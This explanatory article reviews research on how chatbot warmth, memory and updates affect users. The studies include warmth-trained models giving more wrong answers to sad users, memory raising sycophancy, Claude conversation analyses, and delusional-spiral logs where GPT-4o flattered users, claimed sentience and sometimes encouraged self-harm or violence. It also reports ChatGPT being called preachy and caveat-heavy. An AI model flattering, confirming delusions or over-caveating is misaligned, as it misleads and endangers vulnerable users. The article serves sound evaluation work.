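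The researchers took about 3,700 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers. The training used no ratings, so it did not reward the models for exploiting anyone.

The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the gap shrank to 5.24 points. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points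 higher than the originals'.

If 2% of questions came from users who said they were sad and the rest had no added context, the overall error rate would rise by about 7.5 points, and that figure would not show that sad users fared worst.

Standard tests were even less informative. The warm models did about as well as the originals in mathematics and at refusing harmful requests, and only the smallest did worse in general knowledge. To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the training process alone probably doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes.

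Companies may use more elaborate training that avoids this trade-off, and messages that combine sadness with a factual question may be rare, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also didn't measure whether users would be more satisfied with the warm models. It does show that a model can treat some users worse as a side effect of a change in style, without any incentive to single them out.

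### Memory and long conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how a chatbot's memory of past conversations with a user affects its sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full conversation history or a short memory profile drawn from it, and asked them for advice on ten personal conflicts.

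The conflicts came from an internet forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was in the wrong. GPT-4o scored the answers and agreed with the majority of three human judges in 81.5% of a sample. The table shows the share of sycophantic answers without any context and the change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

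| Model | No context | Full history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Some of the increase may have nothing to do with the user, because Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic, and Gemini 9 points, after long computer-generated conversations that contained no personal details.

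On political topics, a model's explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could correctly infer those views from the conversation.

Gender and political views made no significant difference to sycophancy, but 38 students are too few to rule out moderate differences between groups, and the study didn't look for people in a crisis. It therefore can't show whether memory makes a chatbot more sycophantic towards vulnerable users than towards others. Tests without memory can still be badly misleading about people who use the feature, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of sycophancy was 30% without memory and 45 percentage points higher with it.

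## Randomised trials with people

Most of the training experiments measured what a chatbot writes. Finding out how its answers affect people requires a trial with people. As in an A/B test, researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of a chatbot, but they also ask participants about topics such as loneliness or their plans. The results can show whether the version people like best also leaves them best off.

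### Text or voice for four weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. Over four weeks, 981 American adults exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more engaging one, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. A personal prompt might ask for help reflecting on what the participant was grateful for, and a non-personal one might be about remote work and productivity.

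The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (roughly, use that a person can't control). None of these differed significantly between the assigned conditions, although the conversations did.

If the groups were equal in size, each of the three modes had 327 participants, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between two modes. Psychologists usually call that a small effect. So an engaging voice probably has no large average effect over four weeks, but it could still have a very small one, or a large effect on a few people.

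Some earlier claims about this trial are out of date. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (March 2025), a joint statement with MIT, linked brief use of voice to better well-being and prolonged daily use to worse outcomes. It also linked personal conversations to more loneliness but less dependence. The revised paper found no significant effect of either the mode or the type of conversation.

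Another weakness of the claim about voice is that it depended on how long people used the chatbot, which participants chose themselves. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), OpenAI's paper from the same project, similarly found voice users better off "when controlling for usage duration". If only very lonely people type to a chatbot for an hour a day, but a pleasant voice gets all sorts of people to talk for that long, heavy voice users will be less lonely than heavy text users even if the voice has helped no one. A company running an A/B test makes the same mistake if it compares heavy users of the new version with heavy users of the old one, because the update may have changed who the heavy users are. It should instead group people by how much they used the chatbot before the test.

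### Why the heaviest users fared worst

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Fang and colleagues found more dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more or felt more socially attracted to it. OpenAI also reported worse outcomes among people who become strongly attached in relationships and those who saw the chatbot as a friend.

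Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". The trial didn't test whether heavy use causes loneliness, because the researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot. Heavy use could make people lonelier by replacing time with friends, but lonely people may also talk to a chatbot more. Something else, such as a breakup, may also make a person both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

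Suppose a trial has 1,000 participants, of whom 100 have a bad month for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Their loneliness rises by one point, and 60 of them become heavy users. The loneliness of the other 900 stays the same, and 90 of them become heavy users. The average rise is then 60/150 = 0.4 points among heavy users and 40/850, or about 0.05 points, among everyone else. Loneliness appears to rise more than eight times as much among heavy users, although the chatbot has made nobody lonelier. Adjusting for initial loneliness wouldn't help, because the bad month came later.

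Observational studies that follow people for longer have the same difficulty. Hedrih (2026) describes a twelve-month study in which loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots and chatbot use seemed to deepen loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) ran two surveys, about a year apart, of people who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. But only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people dropped out.

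The best test of whether heavy use causes harm would be to randomise the amount of use, for instance by limiting some participants to ten minutes a day. Until someone does that on a large scale, heavy use is a good reason to check on a group of users but poor evidence that the chatbot harmed them. Whatever the cause, the people who fare worst contribute the most activity, so an update that keeps them talking longer will look like a success on usage metrics. They are also easy to miss. OpenAI found that emotional use is concentrated in a small group, which platform-wide averages may hide.

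### Advice that takes the user's side

There is better evidence that people can prefer a chatbot that gives them worse advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on quarrels. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts posted on an internet forum. The forum's members had judged that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Each participant read either GPT-4o's supportive answer or a version rewritten to agree with the forum.

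In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed a sycophantic version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and another version to treat them as unreasonable. They checked that the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots did.

Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower each average rating was with the sycophantic version.

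| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +13% | +13% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more. If a company had run this as an A/B test and looked at ratings and whether participants intended to return, it would have released the sycophantic version. Participants described both versions as objective and fair about equally often, so asking them whether the advice was honest wouldn't have exposed the problem.

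Some of the harm would fall on people who don't take part in any satisfaction survey. If a user decides not to apologise after a quarrel, the friend or relative they quarrelled with is worse off too. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may be why users became less willing to make up.

The result for people's own conflicts is hard to interpret, partly because the comparison version was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the gap may therefore come from a critical chatbot making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. A third group that got no advice would have shown how much each version changed people's intentions. Nobody established who had been in the wrong either, so an apology may have been unnecessary for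 some participants. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because the forum had reached a verdict, but participants had nothing at stake in them. Both experiments measured intentions immediately after the advice, and neither checked whether people went on to apologise.

### Whether some people are more susceptible

Cheng and colleagues asked participants about their age, gender, personality, attitude to AI and use of it. Some of these traits were associated with higher or lower answers overall, but none significantly changed the effect of sycophancy. The researchers conclude that anyone can be susceptible, not only vulnerable or technologically naive people.

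The effect does not seem to have been confined to a gullible minority, but the experiments were too small to show that it was equally strong in everyone. In the conversations about people's own conflicts, sycophancy lowered willingness to repair by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of about 0.135. The standard error for a difference in effect between two halves of the participants would be twice as large, about 0.27. If willingness fell by 0.25 points among people with a cool attitude to AI and by 0.73 among enthusiasts, the effect on enthusiasts would be nearly three times as large, but the difference would still more likely than not be statistically insignificant.

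The traits in the experiment, age and agreeableness, are easy to measure, but they also differ from those the case reports about ChatGPT suggest. The people in those reports were suicidal, deluded or isolated. The researchers chose fairly low-stakes quarrels to spare participants distress, so their finding applies to ordinary arguments among ordinary users.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

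Eight rounds of conversation can't show whether people tire of a chatbot or become attached to it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied this over four weeks. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the population in age, gender and race. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday.

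The researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots that differed in how relationship-seeking they were. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shows a personal interest in the user. The researchers adjusted this trait with a steering vector, a set of numbers they added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations to make the trait stronger or weaker. They used five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (unchanged) to +1 (very warm). They also randomly assigned participants to emotional topics or British politics, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations.

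The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. The first five rows are in points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 (not significant) |
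| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 (not significant) |

People liked the warm versions more but were no better off for using them. The first three rows also show that a company's result depends on which question it asks, since people rated the warm versions as much more engaging but equally helpful.

The warm versions' advantage in engagement also shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth, as people grew used to them and came to like the cold versions more than they had at first. A one-day test would therefore have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth. A longer test would have given a more accurate estimate but led to the same decision, because the warm versions were still ahead at the end.

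Even as the appeal faded, people grew sadder each week about the conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. That isn't necessarily a bad sign, because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, novelty also wears off in good human relationships while attachment deepens. But participants also felt less understood by their chatbot over time with every version, and the decline was faster with the warm ones.

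Engagement and attachment both peaked at the moderately warm setting, +0.5, and were lower at the warmest setting. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median model from 2025 scored about +0.28. A company that tunes warmth by engagement may well end up near the setting that also produces the most attachment.

The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic in offline tests, much as Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training did, so the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness and flattery.

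### Small or missing effects on well-being

Kirk and colleagues put the average difference in emotional health between warm and cold versions at zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. This estimate is precise enough to count against claims that a month of brief chats with a warm chatbot noticeably damages or improves the average adult's mental health. Memory had no effect on emotional or social health either.

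But an average effect of zero is compatible with serious harm to a minority. If a warm chatbot lowered the emotional health of one person in 25 by a full standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the mean would fall by 0.04 standard deviations, which is inside the interval.

After four weeks, participants who had discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had argued about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether emotional talk did harm or political talk did good, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people in a second trial, who had a single session with the chatbot and returned a month later. The people who talked about politics every day were better off than those in the second trial, and the people who talked about their feelings were about the same. Emotional conversations may therefore have taken up time that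 people could have spent on something better for them. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than those within each trial.

Other experiments have found benefits over shorter periods. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions reduced momentary loneliness over a day and over a week, as Stanford Social Innovation Review reports. The loneliest people benefited most, though only temporarily, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research. If that holds up, effects that differ between users can also favour the vulnerable, and a company that made its chatbot colder for everyone might take something away from them. (People who are unusually lonely at the start of a study tend to be less lonely later in any case, so this pattern is convincing only in comparison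 with equally lonely people who had no companion.)

These benefits don't contradict the results over four weeks, because a chatbot can improve someone's mood after each conversation without making them less lonely by the end of the month. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions also improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 more than the cold ones, and this gain shrank over the month.

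### Who showed signs of dependence

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether they came to like the chatbot more or less over the month, and whether they became more or less sad when the conversations ended. In 23% of participants, sadness grew while liking fell, and the researchers treat this combination as a sign of developing dependence.

The difference between the versions is more informative than that figure, because if both trends were random noise, about a quarter of people would still fall into each of the four possible combinations. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern, an increase of about four percentage points. With a warm chatbot and emotional topics together, one more showed it for every 11 people, an increase of about nine points. Because the researchers assigned the versions and topics at random, these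 probably caused the increase. The pattern is a statistical profile, though, and they did not diagnose anyone with a disorder.

The researchers had little chance of finding out whether existing heavy users were at special risk. Before the trial, 4% of participants were using AI every day for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. That is about 80 people, or about 16 in each of the five settings.

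### The people missing from the trials

Both studies in the MIT and OpenAI project excluded anyone who reported being under 18, and Kirk and colleagues also recruited only adults. Their participants, like those of Cheng and colleagues, came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Participants had to be well enough to complete surveys, and those in the month-long trial had to take part nearly every weekday. The results probably apply to many ordinary users, but they may not apply to a teenager in a suicidal crisis or to someone who has stopped sleeping because a chatbot confirmed his theory of the universe.

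Paying participants also hides which of them a new version would have driven away. Ordinary users can leave when a chatbot annoys or upsets them, but paid participants have a financial reason to continue. In the month-long trial, 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed until the last day.

Participants in that trial could press a button to report harm, and they used it only for technical problems. This is some evidence that harmful reactions were not common. But if a version seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would include 0.2 such cases on average, so most trials of that size would include none.

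Even in a larger trial, researchers could hardly justify assigning people in a crisis to a chatbot that they expect to make things worse. They could more easily justify giving such people either the current version or one designed to be safer, with clinicians following both groups. Companies could also add questions about well-being to their own A/B tests, which already include far more people than these trials, some of them in crisis. However, they would get answers only from users willing and able to respond.

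## What records of real conversations show

If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a sample of 1.5 million will contain about 150 such conversations. Records of real use also include the people in a crisis who were missing from the trials. But nobody assigned the users in these records to a chatbot at random, so the records alone can't show what the chatbot caused.

### A week of conversations with Claude

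*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, analyses about 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the three kinds of distortion in each one from "none" to "severe". It also rated four circumstances that might add to the danger, including the user's vulnerability and attachment to the chatbot. Finally, the software grouped similar conversations and a model summarised each group, so the researchers could study common patterns without seeing anyone's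 messages.

Severe distortion of reality means, roughly, that the chatbot confirms a delusion or makes something up and the user hardly questions it. Opus detected this in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe vulnerability, such as an acute mental health crisis, in about one in 300. At those rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe distortion and about 300,000 with severe vulnerability.

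Less extreme cases were much more common in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with roughly 5% on health and under 1% on software development. Software conversations made up about 40% of the total, which lowered the overall rate. The 8% includes people who regularly ask the chatbot whether they are in the right, so it is less alarming than it may sound.

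In most of the conversations with moderate or severe distortion of reality, the user asked the chatbot to confirm a suspicion, it answered with something like "CONFIRMED", and the user built a larger theory on the answer. Some of these users were convinced that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. The chatbot rarely distorted reality by inventing facts.

These ratings describe what a conversation could do to someone. In 0.048% of conversations there were also signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% that the user had acted against their own values. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then told Claude they regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't return to say so.

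The rates depend on how well the models judged the conversations. When a person rated 50 conversations, Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and was within one step 96% of the time. That is good agreement for such a subjective task, but the rates for the rarest categories could still be unreliable. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 conversations as severe, that would produce about 1,100 false cases, and 50 conversations are too few to rule out a 1% error rate. Other errors would make the rates too low. In a separate check, Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus considered moderately or severely distorting. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

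Distortion was more common in conversations with more vulnerable users. Claude could be giving vulnerable people worse answers, but they may also bring it more beliefs that need challenging. Since Opus rated both distortion and vulnerability from the same transcript, a dramatic conversation may have raised both ratings. The experiment with warmer models by Ibrahim and colleagues is better evidence that a chatbot can give sad users worse answers, because the questions stayed the same and only the user's mood changed.

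### Good ratings for troubling conversations

Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than unrated ones, so the researchers could also examine 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. The table compares the thumbs-up rate for the troubling conversations with that average.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Above average |
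| Signs that the user adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user acted against their own values | Well below average |
| Signs that the user adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own | Well below average |

People who come to believe something false usually don't know it, so they have no reason to complain. The low ratings for regretted actions are less informative than they look, because Opus often identified these cases by the regret that users expressed. The last row deserves little weight, because the researchers found no such case in the December sample and no real example on which to check that part of the method.

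The ratings also don't show that distortion itself pleased people, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer. But the pattern was similar across subjects, so a tendency to rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about software doesn't fully explain it. The pattern also fits experiments in which Cheng and colleagues assigned advice at random and found that people rated sycophantic advice higher.

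Another weakness is that we don't know how many conversations go unrated. *Who's in Charge?* gives no figure for Claude, but users of the programming assistant mentioned earlier rated only 0.6% of turns. If a chatbot confirms the delusions of 1,000 people and ten of those people rate the conversation, nine thumbs-up ratings are weak evidence about the other 990.

If the pattern holds more widely, the satisfaction score for conversations about relationships could rise even as those conversations got worse. Suppose 8% of them are troubling, and 90% of those get a thumbs-up, compared with 80% of the rest. The score for all relationship conversations is then 80.8%. If an update doubles the share of troubling conversations to 16%, the score rises to 81.6%.

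The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. This one was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited bad answers, for example by having a user ask the chatbot to decide something for them, and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share of bad answers. So although users apparently liked such answers, this preference model neither favoured nor penalised them much.

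### More troubling conversations and better ratings over time

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion grew over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share of thumbs-up ratings also rose, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later.

Both trends could appear without any increase in the number of troubling conversations. For example, 1,000 rated conversations might include 300 complaints about failed tasks and 20 troubling conversations that users liked. If a more capable model prevents 200 of the failures, and those users leave no rating, the share of thumbs-up ratings rises from 70% to 87.5%. The share of troubling conversations rises from 2% to 2.5%, although there are still 20 of them.

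The researchers considered several other explanations. Conversations on risky subjects became more common, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so the change in subjects can't explain the whole increase. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, which suggests that the new models were not the only cause. The ratings come from different people in different months, so they can't show how much the new models contributed, which an A/B test of the old and new models could have measured.

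### Emotional use among the heaviest users

The Claude study treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a few people account for most of the troubling ones. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) linked conversations to the users who had them. OpenAI's project with MIT included this study of ordinary use as well as the trial.

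It focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day, the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages joined a group of heavy users, whose conversations the researchers then tracked. Automated classifiers checked over 3 million conversations for 25 signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey". (OpenAI's summary mentions nearly 40 million interactions, probably because the classifiers made about 36 million separate judgements.)

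Emotional use was concentrated even within this group. For each sign, the researchers ranked the roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. Most signs appeared in fewer than 1% of most users' conversations. They appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

A tenth of 6,000 is 600 people, and ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time. If an update made all 600 lower their rating from 5 to 1, the average over all users would fall by about 0.000006 points. The total number of emotional users is surely larger, since this group excludes people who type and most people who don't speak English.

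Emotional use isn't necessarily harmful, and many of these people may benefit from it. Heavy users who called ChatGPT a friend in a survey showed more signs of emotional use, so the classifiers do seem to measure something about the relationship. Over time, emotional use held steady or declined for most users but increased for a small group. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives had caused the increase.

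### Chat logs from people with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers looked through all the logs and had another model label each message for 28 features, such as delusional claims or expressions of love. On a sample, the model's labels agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

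The chatbots flattered or affirmed users in most of their messages (the paper gives both "more than 70%" and "more than 80%"). In 37.5% of their messages, they described the user or the user's ideas as greatly important. All 19 users came to treat the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but in 9.9% it encouraged or assisted self-harm. It encouraged the user in a third of the 82 cases where a message was about violence towards others, and discouraged violence in only 16.7%. (One passage in the source gives 17% for encouragement, which may be a mix-up with the figure for discouragement.) One of the users died by suicide while messaging the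 chatbot.

Some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot within months. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. That doesn't prove romantic talk kept people talking, because someone who is already attached will both say affectionate things and stay longer.

The study can't show how common such cases are, since the researchers selected people who reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. It also has no comparison group. GPT-4o flattered many people who came to no harm, and without equally long logs from some of them, we can't tell which of its behaviors were dangerous. The logs are most useful for deciding what to look for in a larger sample.

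Records of real conversations can also be used in offline evaluations. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests newer chatbots on 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. In these tests, the chatbots still showed behaviour linked to such spirals. Different chatbots can receive the same history, so comparing them this way is fairer than comparing logs from different people. But the earlier answers in each history come from the original chatbot, so the test measures how a new model handles a spiral that is already under way, which a safer model might have prevented.

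### When a safer update hurts attached users

An update that makes a chatbot less flattering or intimate can also hurt people. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* reports on a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of two such updates. In February 2023, the companionship app Replika removed erotic role-play after an Italian regulator raised concerns about children, and adults in other countries lost it too. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less sycophantic GPT-5.

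The researchers analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "suicide".

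These posts show that some users were very upset, but not how many. Suppose a forum normally has 100 posts a day, 13 of them negative, and the update brings in 40 more posts from people who only want to complain. The negative share rises from 13% to 38% (53 of 140), even if the regular posters feel the same as before. De Freitas also points out that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users, and that the study looked at words and made no clinical assessments.

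The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes a study by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University of the protest over GPT-4o. She examined 1,482 posts on X from 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment to the model, and about 13% came from people who relied on it for their work. One user wrote that GPT-4o "saved me from anxiety and depression".

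Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned these complaints into a collective protest. Among posts that described the change as forced, about half demanded rights such as the freedom to choose a model, compared with 15% of those with little or no such language. The sample was small, so she calls this result suggestive. Expressions of grief were about equally common however strongly people felt forced. Giving users a choice might therefore calm the protest but do little for people who grieve when their chatbot changes or disappears.

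De Freitas recommends that companies avoid updates that change a chatbot's warmth. This would spare users attached to the chatbot a shock, but it could leave a flattering model in place for people whose delusions it strengthens. Lai suggests that companies could let people keep the old version. That has a similar problem, because the people who choose to keep it may be the ones most dependent on it.

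Neither study followed users long enough to show whether they ended up better or worse off. A fall in satisfaction after such an update may come from people who lost real support, or from people who miss a chatbot that was harming them. To tell these groups apart, a company would have to ask users about their sleep, friendships and mental health before the update and again some months later.

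## Test results by topic and age group in updates of 2025 and 2026

A company can test how an update responds to people in distress without waiting for complaints on Reddit. It can give the old and new versions the same conversations about suicide, delusions or illness and score each subject separately. Developers publish such scores in system cards, documents that report test results for a model or update. Outsiders can use the cards OpenAI has published since October 2025 to compare successive versions of ChatGPT by subject. Since August 2026, they can also compare versions on special tests for teenagers.

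### A large gain in October 2025

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the 15 August version on 13 kinds of content. Each score is the share of answers that comply with OpenAI's rules for that kind of content. The table covers seven of the 13 kinds.

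| Subject | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania ("mental health") | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT ("emotional reliance") | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| Illegal but non-violent acts | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

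If all 13 subjects count equally, the average rose from 74.6% to 87.8%, and two thirds of that rise came from the first two rows. The average rose even though the score on extremism fell slightly. OpenAI gives no margins of error for these scores, so that fall may be due to chance. On a separate test of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%, so the update may also have made the model slightly less reliable on facts.

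The "mental health" label is narrower than it suggests. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with very intense symptoms. Its work on suicide and self-harm already covered the most acute form of depression. Someone with milder depression may not resemble the people in any of the 13 tests.

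### Why the error rates are not rates in real use

The August version scored 27.3% on tests that OpenAI built from difficult examples in real conversations, choosing cases that its existing models didn't yet handle well. The score therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed nearly three quarters of the people with delusions who wrote to it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad answers from older models. The new model writes the next answer, and another model checks it against the rules.

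Testing on hard examples produces enough failures to compare the two versions. Dangerous answers are so rare that 1,000 ordinary conversations would probably contain none, and both versions would get nearly perfect scores.

Choosing examples that older models failed can exaggerate progress. Suppose the old and new versions each give a dangerous answer in 100 conversations per million, but never in the same ones. If the company builds its test from the old version's 100 failures and both versions behave consistently, the old version scores 0% and the new one 100%, although users are no safer. A test made of past failures shows whether the company has fixed them, but it may not include any new failures.

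Still, the October gain was probably real. OpenAI also estimated that the update reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%. Failures on the hard tests fell further, by about 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance.

### GPT-5.1 in real and prepared conversations

In November 2025, OpenAI replaced this model with GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational. It also replaced GPT-5 Thinking with GPT-5.1 Thinking, which adjusts its reasoning time more precisely to each question. This time OpenAI also published early results from its A/B tests. In April 2025, those tests had relied on ratings and usage. By November, OpenAI was also using them to estimate how often the chatbot gave undesired responses in sensitive conversations.

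The table shows these online estimates beside the results on prepared conversations. It compares GPT-5.1 Instant with the October version of GPT-5 Instant, and GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5 Thinking.

| Model and subject | Prepared conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | Slightly worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Instant, emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Worse, low confidence |
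| Instant, self-harm and suicide | No regression reported | No change, low confidence |
| Thinking, mental health | Better | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Better, high confidence |
| Thinking, self-harm and suicide | No regression reported | Better, low confidence |

OpenAI warns that the online estimates have wide error bars because undesired responses are extremely rare and the A/B tests were relatively small. Four of the six rows therefore give little evidence of whether results improved or worsened. A fifth, on emotional reliance with Instant, is worrying mainly because both kinds of test suggest a decline. Only the gain for Thinking on emotional reliance has strong support from real conversations, although the prepared conversations had suggested a slight decline.

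The results for GPT-5.1 Instant also depend on which earlier version it is compared with. It did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant on every subject in the offline tests, but slightly worse than the October version, which people were using, on mental health, emotional reliance, sexual content and violence. Users who had benefited from the October update may have lost a little of that benefit five weeks later, even though the two updates together were an improvement.

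### A less preachy model in March 2026

After complaints that ChatGPT was preachy, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, with fewer unnecessary caveats and conversational dead ends. The new model gave a smaller share of acceptable answers than GPT-5.2 Instant, down from 92.3% to 89.5% on self-harm and from 92.6% to 86.6% on sexual content. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the company saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it reviewed safety in its online experiments.

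The friendlier tone may have caused the failures, since a model that adds fewer caveats may well also write more things it shouldn't. But the update also changed other things, including how the model uses web searches. Testing the explanation would take two versions that differ only in how readily they add caveats.

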